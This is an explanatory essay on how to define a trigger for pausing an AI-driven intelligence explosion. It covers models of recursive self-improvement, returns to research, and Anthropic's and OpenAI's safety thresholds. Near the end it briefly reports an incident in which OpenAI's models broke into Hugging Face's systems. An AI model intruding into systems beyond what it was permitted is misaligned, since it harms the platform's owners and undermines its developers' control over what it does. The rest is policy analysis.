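# Defining the Trigger Point for Pausing an Intelligence Explosion

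## What is a pause trigger, and what must it detect?

A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a halt or slowdown in AI development when met. The idea comes from a debate about recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems building better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Many researchers worry that this process could become self-sustaining and cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid growth in AI ability. A pause trigger must detect that this is happening while people can still act on it.

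In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable systems) signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not say when those tools should be used, and Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. A month earlier, Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* had said that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

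### Good's argument and the loop

The worry goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers states what Good left implicit, that each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn.

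"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's argument gives a reason to expect further improvement, but each machine might be a smaller improvement than the last, and progress would then tail off. Whether that happens depends on a mathematical condition that Good did not state.

Good's threshold, a machine that surpasses people at everything, would also make a poor trigger, because a machine only has to be good at AI research to speed it up. Good expected a long period before ultraintelligence in which people and machines working very closely together would perform the best intellectual feats, and such a period has no obvious start. He also expected little warning at the end of it. When he considered the objection that nobody would pay for a machine of merely human intelligence, he replied that double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are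 we close to an intelligence explosion?*, notes that the word "explosion" implies a discrete starting point, and warns that people could easily cross it without realising.

In the modern version of the loop, described by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. This doesn't require a single machine that surpasses all others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), lists ways AI could improve later AI. It could design better chips or better tools for making them, make the training of the next model cheaper or more effective, fine-tune its own weights (the numbers set during training), or rewrite its harness, the software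 that surrounds a model and lets it act. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, which differs greatly between these routes. A developer can use better software almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, while better chips usually have to wait years for factories.

Writers define recursive self-improvement differently. Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it. Herb Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reserves it for a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Under Ord's definition, a law that stopped development "when recursive self-improvement begins" would have halted the field by 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks. The same law would not have taken effect by September 2026 if it used Scribner's definition. The broad definition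 is more useful for drafting because the drafter must then say how much self-improvement is too much.

"Intelligence explosion" is no better defined. Chan and colleagues use it to mean AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, but concede in a note that defining it precisely is "tricky and remains an area for future work". A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, asked instead about technological progress in general becoming more than ten times faster.

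### What goes into AI progress

AI research requires researchers' labour, computing power for experiments and for training, and data. AI can supply some of these inputs far more easily than others, so a trigger based only on the easy ones may be misleading.

Labour is the input AI supplies directly. Anthropic divides it into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Chan and colleagues estimate how much of this labour AI might one day provide. A large developer can generate around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. An AI system uses roughly half a million tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so the developer's daily output would equal the work of about twenty million researchers, with a factor of ten of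 uncertainty either way. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than present ones, so it describes a potential workforce running on existing chips.

Experiments are harder to speed up because they need chips, and cleverer researchers don't add to the supply. Cleverness may let researchers learn more from smaller experiments, but how far this goes is disputed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and research computing power, which measures how readily one can replace the other. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so adding many AI researchers could plausibly speed up progress without more chips. When they accounted for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means extra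 researchers would achieve very little without extra chips. They warn that the data behind both results are thin.

Training the final model also takes computing power and time. Chan and colleagues put current runs at up to three months or more. AI can help by finding more efficient training methods. Researchers measure such gains with effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A developer who adopts a method that reaches the same result with half the computation doubles its effective compute without buying more chips. The AI workforce also needs chips to run on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore ties the growth of AI labour both to effective training compute, which makes the workers better, and to inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, since more of it allows more workers.

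Data falls somewhere in between. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own successful attempts, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and costly physical experiments. AI research looks more like coding, since an AI agent can change a program, run it and see whether the change helped.

The labour speedup and the progress multiplier, which people often confuse, can differ because labour is only one input to AI progress. The labour speedup is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster overall AI capability advances than it did, or would have, in a comparison case. Suppose a project takes twenty months, ten of them spent on researchers' work and ten waiting for machines. AI that makes the researchers ten times faster cuts the project to eleven months, so the labour speedup is ten but the progress multiplier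 is about 1.8. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports encountering it internally when people could not review code as fast as AI wrote it.

### The parts of a trigger

The closest existing model for a pause trigger is the if-then commitment, described in a primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024). It is a promise that if an AI model has capability X, development will wait until protections Y are in place. The primer calls this capability a "tripwire", and Holden Karnofsky (2024) proposed six candidates in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*.

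Here is an invented trigger for an intelligence explosion:

> If the inspectorate finds that AI capability, scored on a fixed set of tests, rose over the past six months at least three times as fast as its average rate in 2024, every developer above a stated size stops training new models for ninety days.

The trigger has five parts: a quantity to watch (how fast the test score rises), a threshold (three times the baseline), a baseline (the 2024 average), a body that measures (the inspectorate) and a consequence (the ninety-day stop). If any one is missing, a developer who wants to continue has a way to do so.

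Without a named quantity, the rule refers only to "AI progress" tripling, and a developer can point to whichever number has moved least. The ambiguity is real, since Chan and colleagues admit that even modellers do not know how to weigh gains in efficiency against gains in ability. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Another is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

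If a pause rule requires a stop when progress is "much faster" but sets no threshold, everyone may agree that progress is faster while nobody has to stop. OpenAI's endorsement of the July letter has this problem. The company wrote that acceleration "may be so high that the world will need to pace" it, but gave no way to tell when that point has been reached.

The baseline is the earlier period, or the imagined case without AI, against which people measure a speedup. It is the easiest part of a trigger to forget. Suppose the trigger were "three times as fast as the year before", and the pace of progress then doubled every year. The trigger would never fire, because each year's pace would be only twice the previous year's, even though after four years progress would be sixteen times as fast as it was originally.

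If the rule doesn't say who does the measuring, developers will measure themselves, and they hold most of the evidence. Chan and colleagues observe that companies use their newest systems internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. An inspectorate would therefore be of little use without a right of access. But if it had unlimited discretion, a government could use a loose rule to hold back every company except one it favoured.

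The last part of a trigger is its consequence. A rule that "developers shall respond appropriately" would let a developer respond with only a press release. The drafter has to specify who must stop, what they must stop and for how long, though stopping may be the wrong requirement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, which could mean delay without a full halt.

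The invented rule is a rate-based trigger, which fires when progress reaches a stated speed compared with an earlier period. A level-based trigger fires when a system or laboratory reaches a stated ability or share of the work. Ord mentions both kinds among possible restrictions: speed limits on monthly capability gains and enforced pauses at set capability levels.

### False alarms and missed alarms

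Every measurement of AI is somewhat wrong, so any trigger can raise a false alarm that stops work when there is no danger, or miss a real danger and let work continue. According to the Carnegie primer, a false alarm can happen when a model scores too high because it memorised similar problems in training, and a missed alarm when it scores too low because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools.

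Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Suppose that danger begins at three times the baseline pace, and that the inspectorate's readings follow a bell curve around the true pace with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the threshold is three, the trigger misses half the time when progress has just reached the danger point. If the threshold is two, it misses only about 2% of the time, but a harmless pace of 1.5 sets it off in 16% of readings, up from about 0.1%. With four independent readings a year, a year at that harmless pace has about a 50% chance of containing a false alarm. Better measurement can reduce both kinds of error. Halving the standard deviation and setting the threshold at 2.25 would lower each to about 0.1%.

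An automatic stop acts when a reading reaches its setpoint, which engineers place short of the real danger limit to allow for error and delay. How far short depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed one would do. A false alarm delays useful technology and makes people more likely to ignore the next alarm, while a missed alarm may leave no second chance. People who think an intelligence explosion is imminent will want a lower setpoint than people who think it improbable, and better testing will not settle that disagreement. The Carnegie primer acknowledges that those who expect an explosion soon will probably never find commitments to pause at a trigger cautious enough.

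An alarm can also be correct but come too late. The detection lag is the time between a condition becoming true and the responsible people concluding that it is true. If progress is running at ten times its ordinary pace, a three-month lag allows two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress before they reach that conclusion.

### Why fix the condition beforehand

One reason for a government or company to set a pause trigger in advance, rather than watch events and decide at the time, is that the people who would have to stop have strong incentives to continue. The July letter describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country against slowing alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus among AI's builders that no single laboratory can risk slowing down by itself. Anthropic adds that whoever continues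 while others pause could inherit the lead. If a noisy reading lands just above the threshold, people with those incentives will find reasons to call it an error. Some of those reasons will be good, which will make it hard to win the argument for pausing at that point.

Agreement is easier to reach early. According to the Carnegie primer, people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same conditional promise, because the first group thinks the promise will bring protection and the second thinks it will require little more than some testing.

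Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Ord makes a similar point about companies, whose deliberations may fall behind the capabilities under discussion. If a legislature starts debating what "too fast" means only after progress has become too fast, the situation will have changed before it votes.

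A condition published in advance can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A laboratory that privately believes the threshold has been crossed may still continue if it doubts that its rivals agree, or that they think it agrees. A public rule with published measurements removes some of that doubt.

None of this makes a promise binding. The Carnegie primer expresses doubt that voluntary commitments will hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and it warns that conditions written today may look ill-conceived or irrelevant later because they rest on guesses about systems nobody has built. It also suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause, which would release a developer if a rival outside the agreement came close to building more capable models. This clause is a second trigger and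 needs the same five parts. Someone other than the developer seeking release should decide what counts as close.

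## Is there a definite point at which AI progress starts to feed itself?

The threshold in the invented trigger, three times the 2024 pace, was arbitrary. A threshold drawn from theory would be harder to dispute. Several researchers have built models of recursive self-improvement with a threshold at which AI contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating without more chips or more people. The models differ on what has to be true at that point, and a laboratory could pass it without noticing.

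### Returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson proposed the best-known condition in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI systems do all the work of AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so progress can come only from better software, such as training methods, data and harnesses. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

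Which effect is stronger depends on a number called r, the returns to research. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much intellectual work, and it doubles r times each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so the time needed is multiplied by half that factor, or 2^(1/r − 1). The doublings speed up if r is above 1, slow down if it is below 1, and take equally long if it is exactly 1.

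Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days. If r is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.7 times as much research from twice as many workers, so it takes 35% longer, or about 40 days. If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs only 1.8 times as much research, so it takes 11% less time, or about 27 days.

| Doubling of software | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 days | 27 days |
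| Third | 54 days | 24 days |

With r at 1.2, the intervals would never add up to more than about 275 days, however many doublings took place. Taken literally, this calculation implies that software would become infinitely good within a year. Eth and Davidson don't expect that, because r must fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits.

The condition is exact, but the two cases look alike for some time. Three doublings take 125 days in the slower case and 81 in the faster one. Even in the slower case, with r at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year, which Forethought compares, very roughly, with the present yearly gain from software, chips and spending combined. A trigger that required r to exceed 1 would allow this growth even though AI systems could already do all of AI research.

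Researchers estimate r from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew, usually counted in people. Forethought collected central estimates ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, with 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was growing during the historical gains, whereas the model holds it fixed. Chan and colleagues cite later central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The threshold is precise, but the evidence does not settle whether AI research is above or below it.

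### Growth that never becomes vertical

In the equation behind r, each small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Ord objects that each feedback cycle takes time. The most important question in his analysis is whether this generation time can shrink towards zero.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI systems design faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each cycle takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite gain, so speed can never become infinite in a finite time, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. Ord regards this as the default form of an explosion, since he thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily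 close to zero.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. If Ord is right, a law that used this definition would never apply.

In Ord's own picture, the feedback has no sharp beginning. Progress starts on an exponential path at the speed of human research. As AI shortens the generation time, the growth rate rises until the generation time reaches its minimum and progress settles on a new, much steeper exponential. Eventually progress levels off. A trigger that detected only increases in the growth rate could therefore switch off when progress was fastest, because the rate would have stopped rising by then.

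No one could identify the path from a stretch of it either. Whether growth eventually becomes vertical depends on its whole future course, since growth that is slow now can speed up later, or the reverse. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the curve would never become vertical, even though it looks like a runaway process. Even the bend in a curve may depend on the scale. Elo ratings in chess are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is a straight line in Elo and an exponential in the odds of winning.

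Ord also argues that AI progress could be dangerous without being self-sustaining. If AI made research ten times faster and the speedup never grew, each year would bring a decade of progress, even though no threshold would be crossed in any of these models.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. His reproduction number measures whether an improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller improvement in the next round of development:

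> R = (feedback × share that gets through) ÷ rising difficulty

Feedback is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of that increase is realized, because people or machines must still test the ideas, combine them and train a successor. Rising difficulty is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. For example, if a small gain could raise research productivity by 8%, but only three-quarters of that is realized, the actual increase is 6%. If the gain also makes further progress 5% harder, R is 6% divided by 5%, or 1.2. Because R is above 1, the loop amplifies improvements.

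More chips or staff speed up the feedback but also use up easy ideas faster. In Burtsev's basic model, they speed up progress without changing R. A laboratory can therefore advance very quickly with R below 1 or slowly with R above 1, so a steep benchmark curve doesn't show whether R is above 1.

As R passes 1, the rate at which improvements amplify rises smoothly from zero. The delay before a gain leads to better research limits this rate. If R were 1.2 and the delay were half a year, the effect of an improvement would take almost two years to double, however many chips the laboratory added. During that time, the change would be hard to tell from ordinary progress.

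R can also fall back below 1 after crossing it. In one of Burtsev's simulations, it peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 well before AI reaches broad human-level competence. That brief peak and the weaker feedback before and after it bring human-level AI forward from year 24 to year 13, and superintelligence from year 96 to year 25. A trigger tied to R would have switched on and off again years before either event. In another simulation, R never reaches 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Burtsev chose the settings to show the range of possible behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts, but the simulations show that crossing the threshold and being transformed by AI can happen many years apart.

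It is also hard to decide where to measure R, because laboratories learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither is self-sustaining alone, so an inspector who checked them separately would pass both, even though the pair has an R of 1.1.

### Putting figures on the loop

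Burtsev found no data that would fix the terms of his formula. Cunningham and colleagues attempted a rough calculation for a closely related condition. In their model the strength of the loop is the product of three responses:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows, in effect, when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

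If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with chips and people held constant.

They put the response of algorithms to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, using a scale built from the public Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

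To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Over roughly that stretch, engineers' boost from AI rose from about nothing to a self-reported fourfold, or 9% a point. Meeting the threshold throughout would have taken a ninefold boost, and they think even fourfold is too high. But 9% is an average, and they also believe the return per point has been rising, so the latest point could still have met the threshold. Chan and colleagues rely on this work when they judge that AI research has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

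The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. AI may be much better at some parts of the work than at others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Their example is the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress then stalls unless AI has begun to speed up the other parts of the work too.

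Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that measuring AI labour with a single number obscures the difference between capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Models like Eth and Davidson's imply that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, so that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

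A self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI completes its own tasks faster, but progress is still limited by the tasks people do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread across more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines this with data on how long tasks take people, and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to humans. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold. The efficiency return is 1.07, barely above it, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it reflects only the spread of the published evidence.

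A more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Most well-known tests measure AI's abilities, which probably aren't what limits the loop. A developer could cross Tadepalli's threshold by making existing abilities run more efficiently, and a trigger based on new abilities might not detect this.

### The case against a threshold

All these estimates use data from years when computing power grew quickly. If the growing supply of chips made the discoveries possible, the returns to researchers are lower than they appear, and those returns could collapse once chips became the scarce input. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out computing power for experiments.

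Some of the best evidence for this worry comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses. They retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they attributed a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefits depend on scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from changes that would have helped small models as much as large ones. If efficiency improved only at that slower rate, Tadepalli's efficiency return would be about 0.1. That estimate is probably too low, because it is based on the compute needed to train models, while his condition depends on the compute needed to run them.

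Eth and Davidson reply that better software also lets experiments use less computing power, and that laboratories can learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This shows that laboratories can work around a shortage of computing power to some extent, but not that they can do so enough for AI progress to feed itself. The industry has never had a period in which AI labour grew and computing power did not, which is what it would take to settle the question.

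Diminishing returns pose a different problem. Chan and colleagues note that chips, farming and drug development have all needed ever more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. Even if r is above 1 today, it may no longer be by the time AI does all the research, because people will have used up more of the easy ideas. Eth and Davidson answer that there is no good reason to expect the limits of software to lie just above human ability. That seems right, but r could fall below 1 long before software reaches its limits.

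The most direct objection to a threshold is that the feedback loop has no definite starting point. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies arguably contribute to their own improvement, and that AI has done so for a long time. Engineers have long designed better computer chips using tools that run on existing chips.

That rules out a trigger based on the loop's existence, but not one based on its strength, since a weak loop can run for years and then become self-sustaining. The doubters are right, though, that nothing abrupt happens on the day it does. A year's progress and the danger would both be almost the same with an R of 0.95 as with an R of 1.05.

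### What people could know at the time

A laboratory could record some of the relevant quantities itself. It knows when it starts and finishes training each model and when its researchers begin to use it, which gives the generation time. Ord suggests that governments require companies to report this time. The laboratory also knows how it divides its spending between staff, experiments and running AI for research, and it can test each new model to find out how much computing power is now needed to reach a fixed score. Outsiders know much less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, although they think it would be feasible for companies to publish it.

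Analysts can measure the returns only after several doublings. Suppose again that the first doubling of software takes 30 days. If r is 0.9, the second doubling takes 32 days and the third takes 35, while if r is 1.1, they take 28 and 26. If analysts can time a doubling only to within a week, they cannot tell the two values of r apart until the third doubling is complete, when software is already eight times as good. Burtsev's number has the same drawback, because estimating it means comparing successive development cycles, and three cycles of half a year each take eighteen months.

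Whether r will stay above 1, and whether a surge in progress will be brief or lasting, depends on future discoveries, so people will know only afterwards. A rule that required proof of self-sustaining acceleration would therefore take effect only after several rounds of it. An earlier trigger has to be based on something measurable sooner, such as generation time or the cost of running AI at a fixed standard, but there is no theoretical basis for choosing the value of either at which work should stop.

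## Should the trigger watch a level of ability or a rate of progress?

Companies wrote thresholds for AI-driven research before there was a theory to justify them. Anthropic added one to its safety policy in October 2024 and has rewritten it four times since, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. Some of these thresholds use a level of ability, some use a rate of progress and some use both. Crossing one often requires the company to do much less than pause.

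### Anthropic's move from a level to a rate

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. In March 2025 the company split its threshold for AI research into two. The lower threshold was a level of ability, defined as AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was a rate of progress, defined as AI that dramatically accelerated the growth of effective compute. Models came close to the lower threshold first, so Anthropic had to apply that one.

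A company can give a model an entry-level researcher's work and see how it does, but the policy also required Anthropic to make a positive case that each model was still far enough from the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the level of ability with a rate of progress.

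| In force from | Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Lower threshold: AI fully automates entry-level AI research. Higher threshold: AI dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
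| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much |

In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be a labour speedup of two, a much lower bar than a progress multiplier of two. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the progress multiplier, and gave an example. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, two years' growth would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

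Version 3.1 also restored a threshold based on level of ability, though a far higher one than before. It is met if AI could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The July revision added a second baseline. Version 3.1 compared progress with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. Version 3.4 keeps that comparison but also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly.

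Suppose an index of AI ability used to rise by 10 points a year. Ideas have since become harder to find, so it would now rise by only 6 without AI's help, but with that help it rises by 12. Progress has doubled under version 3.1, because 12 is twice 6, but not under version 3.4, because 12 is well below 20, twice the old rate. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue instead of accelerating.

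That is a reasonable way to define an explosion, but the trigger could fire late if the slowdown is temporary. Suppose a chip shortage had cut progress without AI to 6 points a year. When the shortage ended, that rate would return to 10, and with AI still doubling it, the index would start rising by 20 points a year. The trigger would fire only then, although AI had been doubling progress all along.

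Both versions also require that much of the doubling plausibly comes from automated research rather than extra staff or chips, and that the trend points to further acceleration. Version 3.1 required only that continuing the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this "seems likely". The July changes therefore all made the threshold harder to cross. Observers disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

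### OpenAI's two indicators

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this.

One sign is a level of ability, "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a rate of progress. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep doing so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI suggests that a generation might then take four weeks, which implies that one took about twenty weeks in 2024.

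OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speedup a lagging one, presumably because a model must have an ability before the ability can change the pace of research. But the speedup could easily come first, because AI that was excellent at most research tasks and mediocre at a few might speed up progress fivefold without being a superhuman scientist. If chips were the bottleneck, a superhuman scientist might exist for a long time without a fivefold speedup. A trigger that accepts either sign covers both cases.

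*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical threshold would take effect too late and that nobody could measure it. It dismisses the superhuman agent as a sign that comes too late to act on. It estimates that about three years of progress would go by before the threshold was met, assuming that "several months" means six and that progress jumps straight to five times its old pace and stays there.

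The correct figure is 2.5 years, since six months at five times the old pace equals thirty months of ordinary progress. In OpenAI's units, that is six or seven steps the size of o1 to o3. The post rounded up, but its assumptions are generous to OpenAI. If the pace had instead climbed steadily from one to five times the old rate over the preceding year, that year would have contained another three years' worth of progress, for a total of 5.5. Reading "several" as three months would halve the 2.5 years to 1.25. The threshold comes late on any of these readings, but how late depends heavily on the meaning of "several", which OpenAI did not define.

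The complaint about measurement is partly right. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or named a score for comparing two of them, so it is unclear what its trigger would measure, though naming an index would fix that. The post also suggests that the uncertainty of existing measurements might hide a fivefold acceleration. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast training algorithms become more efficient, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so a fivefold change would stand out, but the twofold change Anthropic looks for might not.

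The post contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold unfavourably with Anthropic's twofold one. Anthropic's is lower, but the multiples are not directly comparable because the baselines differ. OpenAI compares progress with 2024, while Anthropic compares it with progress without AI, which may itself speed up as computing power grows. The post's third complaint is that OpenAI evaluates itself. Self-improvement was the only tracked category in the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document published with the model) that had no external evaluators. The post proposes replacing OpenAI's threshold with a fixed time horizon measured by an independent body, which would make the trigger a level of ability again.

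### What crossing the line obliges a company to do

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in Version 3.0, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Under the current version, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which has several consequences, mostly concerning disclosure.

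Anthropic's firmest duty concerns the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model, and the public version omits so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete copy. It then asks the reviewer to publish comments within thirty days. The company also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, have AI search them for problems, and run ambitious security projects. It recommends that every frontier developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its models are secure against theft and have no dangerous goals, but says it cannot promise to meet this standard alone.

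The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors' actions. Otherwise, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision. The board and an independent trust also approve it when the argument for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create.

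Once a model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards must then reduce the risks sufficiently while development continues. But the framework does not define the Critical standard, so OpenAI would stop first and then write the condition for restarting. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival releases a comparable model without them. An internal safety group advises on whether a threshold has been crossed, and the company's leadership decides.

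OpenAI has a higher threshold than Anthropic and a stricter consequence for reaching it. Anthropic's threshold is met at twice the baseline pace and may lead to little more than an outside review. OpenAI's requires five times the baseline pace, sustained for months, but leads to a halt.

OpenAI's framework applies the same halt rule to Critical ability in cybersecurity, and events in 2026 gave some idea of what it means in practice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached that level. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under tighter security. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to a separate incident in which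 its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and described the stronger safeguards that the rating required. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then announced the model's release to paying customers. The Critical rating therefore led to a partial pause of some weeks, followed by a release. This is consistent with the framework, which ties the halt to safeguards rather than to a fixed period, but a reader who saw only the words "halt further development" would probably have expected a longer or more complete pause.

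OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework when that point came, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old categories were still in use in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for Critical ability in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it lists only tests for High ability.

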